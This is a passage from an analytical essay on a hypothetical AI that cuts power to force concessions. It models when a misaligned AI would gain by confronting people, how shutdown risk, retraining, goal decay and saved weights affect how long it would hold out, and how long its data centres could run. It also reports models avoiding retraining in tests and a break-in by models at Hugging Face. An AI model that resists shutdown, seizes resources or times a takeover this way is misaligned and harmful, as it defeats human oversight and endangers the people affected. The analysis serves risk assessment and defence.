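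A fitness-seeking AI would also be an unreliable conspirator. Redwood Research points out that copies of such an AI each seek their own score rather than a shared goal, so one copy would readily inform on another for a reward. A long crisis would probably require many copies to keep to a plan across many tasks. Fitness-seeking AIs are also often easy to satisfy, and developers might be able to get their cooperation by giving them the scores they want.

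There are exceptions. An AI that wants its own way of thinking to do the work throughout deployment has a longer-term interest, and would lose some of what it wants each day an outage kept it from working. A person or another AI with longer-term goals could also bribe short-sighted AIs to help prolong an outage.

Their motives might also change during use. One copy might pick up an ambitious goal from an ambitious assignment and spread it to others through shared memory. The essay calls this speculative but notes that it might only need to happen once. It also warns that sufficiently capable fitness-seekers might eventually take control by force, because that would be the most reliable way to secure their rewards. So evidence that an AI was short-sighted when first deployed is not enough to show that it would be short-sighted in a crisis.

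### How far ahead an AI must care

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith studied the related question of whether an AI would deceive its developers by performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. He called this "scheming" and put the chance of it at about 25% if developers used standard methods to train an AI that had coherent goals, understood its situation and was somewhat more capable than people.

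A schemer needs goals that extend beyond the current episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes the AI to do well. Even then, its goals may not extend far enough. The AI has no reason to prepare for an escape or takeover that would come after the last moment it cares about, and it also needs time afterwards to use the power it has gained.

The same requirement applies to an outage crisis. If it takes 60 days to force people to hand over hardware and another 200 to turn that hardware into something the AI values, the AI must care about outcomes at least 260 days away, and one that cares only about the next month has no reason to start the crisis.

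An AI that deliberately starts a months-long crisis likely has goals that extend past the end of it, so it would probably be more patient than a typical AI. This is a good argument for taking patient AIs seriously, but it is weaker if the AI expected a quick surrender. An AI with a short horizon might cut off the power because it expected people to give in within days, and then find itself in a much longer crisis than it would have chosen. A long horizon is also compatible with steep discounting, since an AI can care about next year and still value a payoff a quarter less for each month it has to wait.

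Carlsmith suggests that training on shorter tasks might make scheming less likely, but he expects developers to have reasons to train AIs to pursue long-term goals. He also notes that an AI concerned only with its score in the current episode could still try to escape or take over, especially if the episode was long.

### Time preferences in language models

Researchers have tried to measure how current language models weigh time, usually by offering them a choice between money now and more money later. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) offered models either $1,000 immediately or an amount from half to 30 times as large after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the paper estimated the later sum that a model valued the same as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, the model had discounted the later money by half.

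GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit generally improved as models got larger. The researchers took this to mean that larger models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve does not establish that, because a hyperbolic curve with a large discount parameter k discounts next month very heavily. They also excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve from the main analysis, so the results describe only the more consistent models.

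Other studies conflict on whether models are more patient than people. *LLM economicus?* used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model tested discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse with a standard 27-question survey. Claude and Gemini models had a discount rate (k) of 0.0016 a day, compared with 0.013 for the human control group in an earlier study. At those rates, a 30-day delay reduces a payoff's value by about 5% for the models and 28% for the people.

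The patience in that survey did not hold up well under closer questioning. Rios-Sialer and colleagues took two small Qwen3 models and varied the later reward to find the point at which each model's answer changed. For the smaller model, these points implied an average k of 0.076, about 30 times what the survey had indicated. When made to reason before answering, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week, citing the usefulness of having money immediately. The larger model, told to answer as a heroin user, chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take the same $54 at once, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

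The strongest models did better on their test of deadlines. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, and in some versions set a deadline of one to five years, which only the $20,000 could meet. In those versions, the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3 were among those that chose the $20,000 at least 95% of the time. One small Qwen model chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it favoured whichever option came first. The better models can evidently take account of a deadline they are given, as an AI planning an outage would need to, but this does not mean that they have deadlines of their own.

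*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested for a more basic kind of consistency. A sensible chooser should be more willing to wait for a larger reward and less willing to wait when the delay is longer. Most of the models tested, including several designed to reason at length, did not reliably do this.

Instructions can also change how patient a model appears. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when prompts encouraged them to think about the future.

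A version of the Stanford marshmallow experiment produced a larger effect. The original tested whether children could resist one treat to get two. In *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) ran their version 19,200 times with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Eating the marshmallow earned one point, and waiting about 20 simulated minutes earned two. The model waited to the end in 76% of runs, but its odds of eating in any given minute were 66 times as high when playing a child as when playing an adult. With no assigned age or appetite, it almost always waited.

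Researchers can also change these choices by altering the model's internal activity. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) found a pattern of activity in Qwen3-32B that distinguished short-term from long-term answers, and added or subtracted it while the model chose between sums of money. Without this change, a later reward had to be about 2.7 times as large as the immediate one for the model to choose it, averaged over delays from an hour to ten years. Strongly pushing the model toward the long term lowered this ratio to 1.1, and pushing it toward the short term raised it to 8.3. For a ten-year delay, the ratios under the two settings differed by a factor of more than 56. These were large disturbances to the model's activity, but the results suggest that developers may be able to adjust an AI's patience without changing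 whether it feels anything.

### Why stated choices are weak evidence about a strategic agent

An AI's answers about money are a poor guide to how long it would wait to achieve its goals. Someone who has $1,000 today can invest it or pay off a debt, so even an otherwise very patient person has reason to discount later money. An AI could give ordinary answers about dollars and still be willing to wait a million years for a galaxy. Mráz and Shenk also wrote their questions as requests for advice from a user who had received an offer, so the answers may reflect what the model thinks a person should do.

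The models also lose nothing by waiting in these experiments. In the marshmallow test, a program tells the model that another minute has passed, and the model writes another short reply. A real outage might reduce an AI's computing power or make it miss a deadline, and a model's choice about an imaginary marshmallow is weak evidence of how it would respond to either.

The way a preference question is asked can affect the answer as much as which model is asked. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with their choices in concrete dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to pick a side in every question, the correlation between its stated values and its choices was about 0.2. When it could decline to rank values in the abstract questions, the correlation rose to about 0.7. When models could also decline to choose in the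 dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many of them. The study did not test choices about time, but a survey that forces a choice between now and later may likewise record a preference where the model has none.

An AI that could plan an outage would also have a reason to hide its preferences. Carlsmith warns that schemers would pretend to be aligned on tests of their motives. An AI that expected to bargain with people later might want to seem short-sighted during testing, so that people would trust it with more, and endlessly patient once the power was off. Its behaviour on long tasks, where waiting left less of something it was visibly working to get, would be better evidence than its answers to a questionnaire, if it did not know anyone was measuring its patience.

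## How does the risk of shutdown or retraining raise the price of waiting?

Even an AI that cares as much about next century as about today has a reason to hurry if people might delete it next week. The longer an outage lasts, the more time people have to find the AI's computers, cut off their power or retrain it.

The risk of shutdown or retraining compounds over time, just as discounting does. If the AI has a constant chance h of being shut down or retrained each month, its chance of getting through t months is (1 − h)^t. At 5% a month, 0.95^6 is about 0.735, so even an AI that does not discount at all loses about 26% of its expected payoff by waiting six months. If the AI also discounts by a factor of d each month, a payoff t months away keeps only d^t × (1 − h)^t of its value.

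In the table below, the AI values future gains as much as present ones, is sure to win if it survives, and could safely settle today for half of what it would win.

| Hazard rate per month | Chance of permanent loss within six months | Longest wait to double the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 5.7 years |
| 5% | 26% | 13.5 months |
| 20% | 74% | 3.1 months |
| 50% | 98% | 1 month |

The risk of shutdown or retraining makes the biggest difference to an AI that would otherwise lose least by waiting. An AI that wants distant galaxies loses only about one part in 5 billion of them for each year of delay. If it also faces a 5% chance of shutdown or retraining in a given month, its expected loss from waiting that month is roughly what it would lose in 250 million years of safe waiting.

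A discount rate is part of what the AI wants, whereas the hazard rate depends mostly on what people do and how easily they can reach the AI. The hazard rate also matters only to the extent that the AI can change it. If people would be just as likely to delete the AI after it gave in, the risk of deletion is no reason to give in.

### When an AI would gain by fighting

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a closely related choice, between staying under human control and seizing power. The AI earns a reward r in each period it runs, and people permanently shut it down with probability p per period. Saklakov uses γ for the discount factor, whereas Mohseni used it for the cost of conflict.

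Let V be the value to the AI of staying under human control. It earns r now, and with probability 1 − p it reaches the next period in the same position as before. So V = r + γ(1 − p)V, which gives

V = r / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, V is about 50r. With no risk of shutdown, V would be r/(1 − 0.99), or 100r, so a 1% risk per period roughly halves the value of the AI's future.

If the AI confronts people instead, it takes a one-time loss C, goes without its reward for one period, and then earns r in every later period with no risk of shutdown. This is worth 99r − C, so the AI gains by confronting people if C is less than about 49r. For an AI with γ = 0.9 that faces a 10% risk per period, the threshold is less than 4r. An AI with γ = 0.5 would not confront people even if C were zero and it faced a 50% risk of shutdown each period.

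On these figures, a patient AI has the most to gain from a fight, because it puts the most value on the years it would lose to a shutdown. Saklakov concludes that a far-sighted misaligned AI would seize power by default.

But to keep the analysis simple, he openly assumes that the AI always succeeds, that it succeeds at once, and that success ends all risk. These assumptions rule out an outage crisis, in which the AI has started a confrontation but has not yet won it.

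Suppose first that the AI gets one attempt and people delete it if it fails. Even if making the attempt loses the AI nothing, success is worth 99r and obedience about 50r, so the AI needs more than a 51% chance of winning.

Now suppose the AI is certain to win if it survives, but winning takes time. During the crisis it gets no reward and faces a new hazard rate, and afterwards it is safe. The next table gives the longest crisis the AI would prefer to staying under human control, again with γ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period if it obeys.

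| Hazard rate per period during the crisis | Longest crisis worth starting |
|---|---|
| 0% | 68 periods |
| 1% | 34 periods |
| 5% | 11 periods |
| 20% | 2 periods |

Lost output explains only a little of this. If the AI kept earning its full reward throughout the crisis, perhaps because its data centres were outside the affected region, the limit at a 5% hazard rate would rise only from 11 periods to 14.

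Once the crisis has begun, the AI can no longer get 50r by obeying, because people who have spent weeks without electricity are unlikely to go back to treating it as they did before. If giving in would leave it with a 20% chance of shutdown per period, obedience is worth only about 5r. An AI facing a 5% hazard rate should then be willing to hold out for up to 49 periods. The risk of shutdown is therefore a strong reason not to start an outage crisis but a weaker reason to end one, and it may be no reason to end one if people threaten to delete the AI when it surrenders.

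Saklakov also argues that if the AI would gain by fighting and both sides know it, people should shut it down first, so no stable peace is possible. This requires people to know what the AI wants, which he points out could be computationally intractable to check. He keeps p fixed, but notes that an AI expecting an attack in effect faces a higher p. An AI that has just turned off a country's power should probably expect an attack.

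Some AIs might not respond to the risk of shutdown at all. Thornley (*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. He proves that, under certain further conditions, such an agent would ignore how likely it is to be shut down earlier or later. Threats of shutdown would not make it settle sooner, but it would also have no reason to resist shutdown, so people could turn it off.

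### Goals that change while the AI waits

A retrained AI may keep running but work toward a different goal. If the new goal is very different, retraining serves the old one no better than deleting the AI would. Platformer reports that current models have sometimes acted to avoid retraining in controlled tests, though this doesn't show that they have lasting goals.

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI secretly waiting for a chance to take over could be making a mistake from its own point of view, because it is still in training. Training might alter its goal by accident, its developers might alter it on purpose, or they might drop the model because a better one has appeared or the company has changed its chief executive.

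When an AI performs well in training only as a tactic, its real goal no longer affects its score. According to the post, this means that nothing in training protects the goal from accidental change. The AI might learn to steer its own training to preserve its goal, but it would have to learn this before it was capable of a takeover.

The AI then has to weigh "goal decay" against its improving chance of success, which implies a best compromise waiting time. The post gives no figures, but an example shows how this works. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of success today and gains three percentage points a month, while each month of training removes 5% of whatever remains of its original goal. After t months, an attempt is worth

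(0.10 + 0.03t) × 0.95^t.

This is highest at 16 months, when the AI has a 58% chance of success but only 44% of its goal is left. If its goal decays by 10% a month, the best time to attempt a takeover is at six months, when its chance of success is 28%. Faster goal decay therefore leads to an earlier and weaker attempt, which is the post's main conclusion. The first AI to try might be much less capable than people expect, and easier to defeat.

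The post also considers risks outside training, such as the collapse of a project or company. It suggests these are probably smaller than the risk from training, but an AI could do little about them, so they would limit how long it could wait for the last few percentage points of certainty.

Commenters raise several objections to the post. One thinks that an AI weaker than the rest of the world would be more likely to trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values than to gamble on a takeover. Another doubts that AIs have fixed goals, and if they don't, they would not rebel early to protect them. A third thinks AIs would be less rational than the post assumes, so some early systems would break out too soon and others would wait too long. Someone replies that any system with even a 5% chance of taking over would probably reason quite well. The third commenter agrees that this applies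 to reasoning about the world, but says it might not apply to how an AI treats its own values and future selves, which its training may never have tested.

The post assumes that goals change gradually and that the AI can predict how fast. It acknowledges that an AI willing to accept one small change might keep accepting more until it no longer wanted what it originally wanted.

Waiting is probably a worse trade-off for the AI during an outage crisis than it is in secret. An AI that waits in secret becomes more capable with each round of training, which makes the wait worthwhile. Once it has cut off the power, its developers have little reason to keep improving it, and they would certainly want to change its goals if they could get at its weights. Its chance of winning might still rise as people grew desperate, or fall as they found ways to restore service without it. So the threat of retraining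 might lead an AI to start an outage crisis sooner, but it would then be less able to sit through it.

### What people might do

The hazard rate in a crisis depends on how well people can fight back. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes a two-stage response. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by denying it data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Neutralisation then removes the AI itself, which could otherwise return as soon as people lifted the restrictions.

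He sorts containment measures into three classes. The mildest disrupt at most a single data centre. The next class shuts down computing clusters or entire cloud regions and disrupts networks. The most severe shuts down power and production on a huge scale. He would reserve that for an imminent loss of human control, because it could cut off medicine, food and water for billions of people. Against a hostile AI, officials would keep each measure in place until they had verified it had worked.

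This plan would work against an AI that was relying on people to run out of patience. If it offered to restore the grid, officials might refuse to reconnect its data centres until they were sure it was gone. People would also have less to lose by cutting off a region's electricity if the AI had already done so.

Gruetzemacher argues that stronger food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power would help deter an AI. Officials would be more willing to order a shutdown they knew people could survive, and the AI would be less sure of winning. In bargaining terms, these preparations lower people's losses from waiting and raise the AI's hazard rate.

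He is less confident about neutralisation, because a hostile AI might leave dormant copies behind or deceive the people trying to remove it. The most reliable remedy would be to keep the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected equipment, but he doubts people would do this unless the damage was close to threatening human survival.

The most drastic measures might also fail. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and special-purpose AI programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power or hunt it down. He concluded that none was likely to be reliable.

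Buildings would shield many computers from an electromagnetic pulse, and the attack could wreck electrical grids and look to other countries like the start of a nuclear war. The internet has so many alternative routes that shutting it down completely is probably impossible, and even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. A program able to hunt down a powerful AI might need almost as much freedom as its target, which would make it hard to control. Vermeer thought such programs were more likely to work than the other two options, but called them highly speculative.

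His doubts are about an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and might be able to survive without human maintainers. He deliberately left out local measures, and suggests that where people can identify particular targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better than a pulse. The hazard rate could therefore be very low for an AI with working copies in places nobody can find, and very high for one that needs a few large buildings with public addresses.

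Fortune (2026) drew a similar distinction after the July break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI could still identify the model responsible and control access to it. A model that nobody could locate or shut off would be a harder problem.

OpenAI's response is some evidence of what a developer does when it still has control. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. Staff must now pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and the company eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown automatically. OpenAI also admitted that a team had seen early signs of trouble in late May, and that some of them should have led to a faster response. An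 AI that had issued demands could not count on such a slow response.

The hazard rate is unlikely to stay constant during a crisis, and it will rise if officials move from mild measures to harsher ones. Suppose it is 1% in the first month and doubles every month. The AI then has an 86% chance of surviving four months but only a 49% chance of surviving six, so it has good reason to settle before the fifth month.

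An AI that didn't know its monthly risk of shutdown or retraining might grow more confident of surviving as time passed. Suppose it starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20%. After surviving six months, it should think there is a 78% chance that the risk is 1%, and the risk it expects for the following month falls from 10.5% to about 5%. People might by then have tried their best ideas for stopping it, in which case it would be right to feel safer.

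### If people keep the weights

The calculations so far treat a shutdown as permanent, but people can turn an AI off and keep its weights. *Future agents shouldn’t care about being undeployed for misbehavior*, a forum post from August 2026, argues that an AI with long-term goals should hardly mind being turned off in this way. After OpenAI stopped running one of the models from the Hugging Face incident, people on social media hinted that future AIs would draw the dangerous lesson that, if the penalty for any misbehaviour is death, an AI that is going to misbehave might as well do it on a grand scale.

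The post replies that developers soon stop running nearly all their models anyway. Half of the publicly deployed models from OpenAI and Anthropic have lasted about a year and a half or less, and internal research versions usually last even less time. If an AI has real goals in the world, most of what it could achieve lies in futures where people avoid building a hostile superintelligence and still have its weights. Losing a few months of use now would be trivial by comparison.

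The post says that OpenAI did not delete the weights, and the company's statements support this. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 28 that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it. In August it described the weights as quarantined. In neither statement did OpenAI promise to keep the weights permanently or to run the model again.

Anthropic has made a more definite promise to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy but noted that it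 makes the models' survival depend on the company's. He suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

Saved weights can greatly reduce the effective hazard rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that people turn an AI off, but if they do, a 90% chance that they later restart it with its goals intact and let it pursue them. Its chance of permanent loss is then 0.5% a month. If it doesn't mind the delay, waiting six months lowers its expected payoff by 3%, instead of the 26% it would lose if every shutdown were permanent.

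The 90% figure is very generous for a misaligned AI. People might restart it in a locked laboratory to study it, or retrain it first, and neither would do much to advance a goal about the outside world. An AI with a deadline next month gains nothing from a restart in ten years. Saved weights help most if the AI is patient and wants something that people are willing to give it.

An earlier forum post, *Do not delete your misaligned AGI*, describes an AI of this kind. A small amount of resources and protection would give it most of what it could ever want, for instance by letting it live in a pleasant simulation on a computer that people agreed to keep running. If people stored such an AI, they could reward it later for cooperating, but if they always deleted misaligned AIs, it would have nothing to lose by trying to escape. The post concedes that its assumptions probably don't all hold, but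 argues that storage is so cheap that developers should store misaligned AIs anyway.

One commenter objected that storage makes escape easier, since an accomplice could seize power and then release the stored AI. Another thought that stored AIs would generally want people to stay in charge, because people could revive them. But they would willingly help a rival AI that credibly promised to do the same, unless people could destroy the stored copies first.

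How long an AI holds out in an outage crisis depends a lot on what people promise it. Suppose the AI values winning at 100, storage followed by a modest reward at 30, and deletion at 0. If people will give it the 30 whether it concedes or they defeat it, it risks only the losses from delay by holding out for 100. If they will give it the 30 only if it concedes, and will delete it if they defeat it, it should hold out only if its chance of winning is above 30%. Promising to keep the weights no matter what could therefore lengthen a crisis, while making the promise conditional on the AI's conduct could shorten it.

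The AI would also have to believe the promise not to delete it. *Do not delete your misaligned AGI* suggests that it could, because people enjoy monuments and mythical creatures and would want to keep a few strange minds around. But people might be less willing to keep the AI after a winter without electricity.

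## How long would the AI's computers last?

An AI's computers can fail during an outage even if nobody attacks them. Those inside the blackout stop when their backup fuel runs out, usually within days. Those with a working power supply last longer, but they break down over months unless somebody repairs them. Weights on a switched-off drive need no electricity, though some drives may start to lose data within months. Any of these limits could end a crisis before a patient AI would concede.

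### Batteries, diesel and refuelling

When the grid fails, batteries power a data centre for a few minutes while its diesel generators start. The generators can then run for as long as their fuel lasts. Well-supplied sites store enough for up to about 96 hours, and many store less.

A large data centre running on diesel generators would need many fuel deliveries a day. A diesel generator burns roughly a quarter of a litre for each kilowatt-hour it produces. A 100-megawatt data centre uses 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, so it would burn about 600,000 litres, or 20 road tankers of 30,000 litres each. A one-gigawatt AI campus would need 200 tankers a day.

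Lawrence (2026), in *Resiliency will be re-examined, but few will compromise*, reports that the Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, has identified plans for more than 300 campuses of over 100 megawatts since 2021. Full backup power at that size often costs tens of millions of dollars, and some people in the industry think AI training sites can do without it. Lawrence expects most builders to pay for it anyway. At a site without generators, the AI's computers would shut down within minutes of a blackout.

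Suppliers may also be unable to deliver. During the Spanish blackout of April 2025, Airbus's data centre in Madrid ran critically short of diesel because fuel suppliers were overwhelmed, even though most of the country had power again within a day. Lawrence adds that a major grid failure can leave operators short of staff and cut their communications. An AI that blacked out a region for weeks would face the same problems on a larger scale.

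The AI could make its fuel last longer by computing less. If it switched off 90% of its computers and their cooling, a four-day supply would last about 40 days. In practice the fuel would run out somewhat sooner, because pumps and network equipment use some power however little computing the site does.

The AI might need very few computers just to keep negotiating. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *ReviveMoE*, a Huawei paper on recovering from hardware failures, that one deployment of the large language model DeepSeek V3 required at least 320 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation, for the main stage of producing text. If each GPU drew 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they would draw 480 kilowatts in total. Enough fuel to run a 100-megawatt site for four days would then power them for more than two years.

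This is a good argument that the AI could outlast the usual 96 hours, but it would have to give up nearly all its other work. The generators would also need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours of running, and people could find the site and drain its tanks.

### Who gets electricity and fuel first

People can also make a data centre use its own fuel while the grid still works. Before a winter storm in January 2026, the US government told grid operators to be ready to call on backup generators at data centres, factories and shops, according to Mint's *Trump administration taps data centres for backup power ahead of snowstorm*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Secure Texas Grid* (2026) then announced an order for Texas lasting from January 24 to 27. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

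According to ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2026), ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, could email a data centre covered by the order and require it to switch to its generators once ERCOT had used nearly all its other reserves. The order exempted generators serving hospitals, emergency call centres, water treatment, air traffic control, defence sites and gas pipelines. Data centres covered by the order could still be disconnected from the grid if the shortage got worse.

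Two days later, the department gave similar powers to PJM, the country's largest grid operator, and two units of Duke Energy. Bloomberg Law's *Diesel Poised to Rise as Grids Look for Data Center Backup Power* (2026) reported that this would in effect divert electricity from industrial customers to households and others on the grid, and that it risked raising fuel prices. But according to Bisnow, neither PJM nor ERCOT asked data centres to start their generators during or immediately after the storm.

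The government has used the same approach since. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Due to Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced a two-day order for PJM in September, ahead of hot weather and planned work on transmission lines. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported another in October.

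The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, passed in 2025, made a similar power permanent. It covers new or expanded connections for sites that use more than 75 megawatts. If such a site has backup generators that can meet at least half its demand, ERCOT can have the local utility require the site to run them or use less electricity. As with the January order, ERCOT must first use nearly all its other reserves.

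The law also requires utilities to be able to cut off new large customers when the grid operator has to disconnect customers to prevent a wider collapse. The necessary equipment must be in place before the customer connects. The requirement applies to customers that connect to high-voltage transmission lines after December 31, 2025, except some critical industrial sites and gas facilities. DiGangi (2026) reported in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* that state regulators dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and extended some deadlines when they adopted their rules in September.

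None of these measures was designed for a hostile AI, and the emergency orders lasted only days. But in an outage crisis, officials could use similar powers to make the AI's data centres run on their own diesel, saving grid electricity for homes and hospitals. An AI that had expected to be unaffected by the blackout would then depend on stored fuel.

Priority rules could also help the AI. Lawrence notes that some governments have classed data centres as critical national infrastructure, which in some places will help the centres get fuel first during a large outage. If an AI shared a building with hospital records and payment systems, officials might keep sending fuel because people needed those services. Officials would have to move the services elsewhere before they could safely let the site run out.

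### Whether off-grid sites escape the problem

Some AI developers are building their own power plants instead of waiting years for a grid connection. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* cites a count of 59 data centres, totalling about 90 gigawatts, that plan to generate power on site. Another firm tracks only 12 projects, totalling about 10.6 gigawatts, that would use on-site generation as their main supply.

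On-site generation protects the AI from a grid failure and from an order to leave the grid. A gas-powered site can also run for as long as its pipeline delivers gas, so the 96-hour limit on stored diesel does not apply. But in a crisis, a utility crew could stop the supply by closing a valve on the pipeline, and gas networks need electricity for some compressors and controls. Officials can also block a pipeline before it is built. Axios reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for a 2.5-gigawatt campus planned for Oracle and OpenAI, which could delay the project by years.

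Off-grid sites have also had trouble staying on, even with engineers to fix them. A smaller one in Virginia had to run on diesel when its gas turbines went down for 24 hours. A campus built for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, reportedly went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment.

A data centre beside a power plant may still be affected by problems on the grid. Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm* that the approval requires the data centre to cut its consumption quickly during grid emergencies. A hydroelectric dam or nuclear reactor could supply a data centre for much longer without fuel deliveries, but the AI would still depend on the people who run the plant unless it had robots to replace them.

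### Servers that nobody repairs

An AI with enough electricity would still lose computers to ordinary faults. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied errors on Delta, a research supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 GPUs. Their main data cover 855 days and two Nvidia chips, the A40 and the A100. Results for the newer H100s are preliminary because those chips had only recently arrived and were lightly used.

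Across 63,253 recorded errors, a server ran for an average of 67 hours between errors and took 0.3 hours to return to service, so it was available about 99.5% of the time. Even this little downtime matters for a large training job, because one failed GPU can stop all the others.

Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job that needed 800 GPUs at once, with a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour. If each recovery took 40 minutes, the job needed 160 spare GPUs, or 20% extra. If each took 5 minutes, 5% extra was enough. Both figures are for the spare capacity needed while failed machines recover, so they don't show how long a data centre would last if failed machines never recovered.

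Delta's records also show that one memory error continued for 17 days because no monitoring had prompted staff to reset the GPU.

*The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) is a better starting point for estimating permanent losses. Over two years, about 2% of the servers in IBM's Vela cluster crashed each month on average, and 5% did in the worst case. The main cause was failure of the board that holds the GPUs, which usually required the vendor to fix or replace the system. Li and colleagues cite this work for a failure rate of 2% to 5% a month, which makes 5% sound more typical than it was.

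If nobody repairs any servers, these losses compound like a monthly risk of shutdown. After a year, the share of servers left is 0.98^12, or 78%, at IBM's average rate and 0.95^12, or 54%, at its worst rate.

The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar figure for a cluster of thousands of GPUs. Its operators cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1%, or about 3% a month. The table compares the three rates.

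| Failure rate with no repair | Left after 6 months | Left after 1 year | Left after 2 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a month | 89% | 78% | 62% | 34 months |
| 0.1% a day | 83% | 69% | 48% | 23 months |
| 5% a month | 74% | 54% | 29% | 14 months |

These losses would reduce the AI's output gradually. If its output depended only on the number of working servers, it would lose about 10% of a year's output at a 2% monthly failure rate and 23% at 5%. A training job that needed a fixed number of servers could run at full speed until it ran out of spares. IBM keeps about 10% of its servers in reserve, which would cover failures for about five months at the average rate and two months at the worst rate.

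### Why the simple sum can be too pessimistic

Many failures interrupt a job without ruining any hardware. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting AI training, reports that 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance cleared when staff restarted training on the same machines. In another study, of 256 GPUs, restarting the software could fix 73% of failures. Because these figures differ so much, the share for any particular data centre is very uncertain.

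The number of servers left after a year would depend heavily on how many interruptions a restart could clear. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, 78% of them related to hardware. If every interruption removed a server for good, 43% of the servers would be left after a year. If 22.7% of interruptions cleared on restart and the rest removed a server for good, 52% would be left. If 73% cleared, about 80% would be left.

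That range is close to the one from IBM's figures, but it probably still exaggerates the losses. *Leto* counts a fault as more serious if it needs a hardware reset, and an AI that controlled the servers could do many of those resets remotely. On Vela, the most common problem was a slow connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, and a reset fixed it at least 95% of the time.

Faults are also concentrated in bad machines. On Delta, a single GPU produced 99% of the most common type of memory error. When Cui and colleagues excluded the GPUs with the most errors, the average time between errors on a server rose from 67 hours to 190. According to the BlueLM report, machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. Once the worst machines had dropped out, the rest might fail more slowly than the table assumes, at least until they began to wear out.

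Some servers that operators set aside may still work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs over 55 days, explains that operators sometimes exclude a server because it is slow or they suspect it will fail. An AI short of computers could put some of these back into use.

Recovery no longer needs a person at every step either. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of roughly 2,000 AI chips where jobs recovered automatically from 43% of hardware failures in March 2025 and 98% in July. But the software did not repair the broken chips, and repair time for a server still depended mainly on when an outside company could service it. The paper gives a best-case time of about five hours for returning a server to use, if replacements are available immediately.

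An AI might also keep running with parts missing. Li and colleagues built their system for cases where nobody can easily replace a failed chip. DeepSeek V3 divides some of its work among many "experts", parts of the model that handle different pieces of text. When the researchers removed one in 32 of them, as might happen if a chip failed, accuracy hardly changed. Their system restored service in about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart. But they designed it for a single failed chip, and it does not handle failures that take out several servers at once.

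### Faults that stop a whole site

The simple sum can also be far too optimistic, because it treats servers as if they failed one at a time. In a data centre, thousands of servers share power, cooling, network and storage. If a cooling system fails and nobody fixes it, the servers have to shut down even if every GPU still works.

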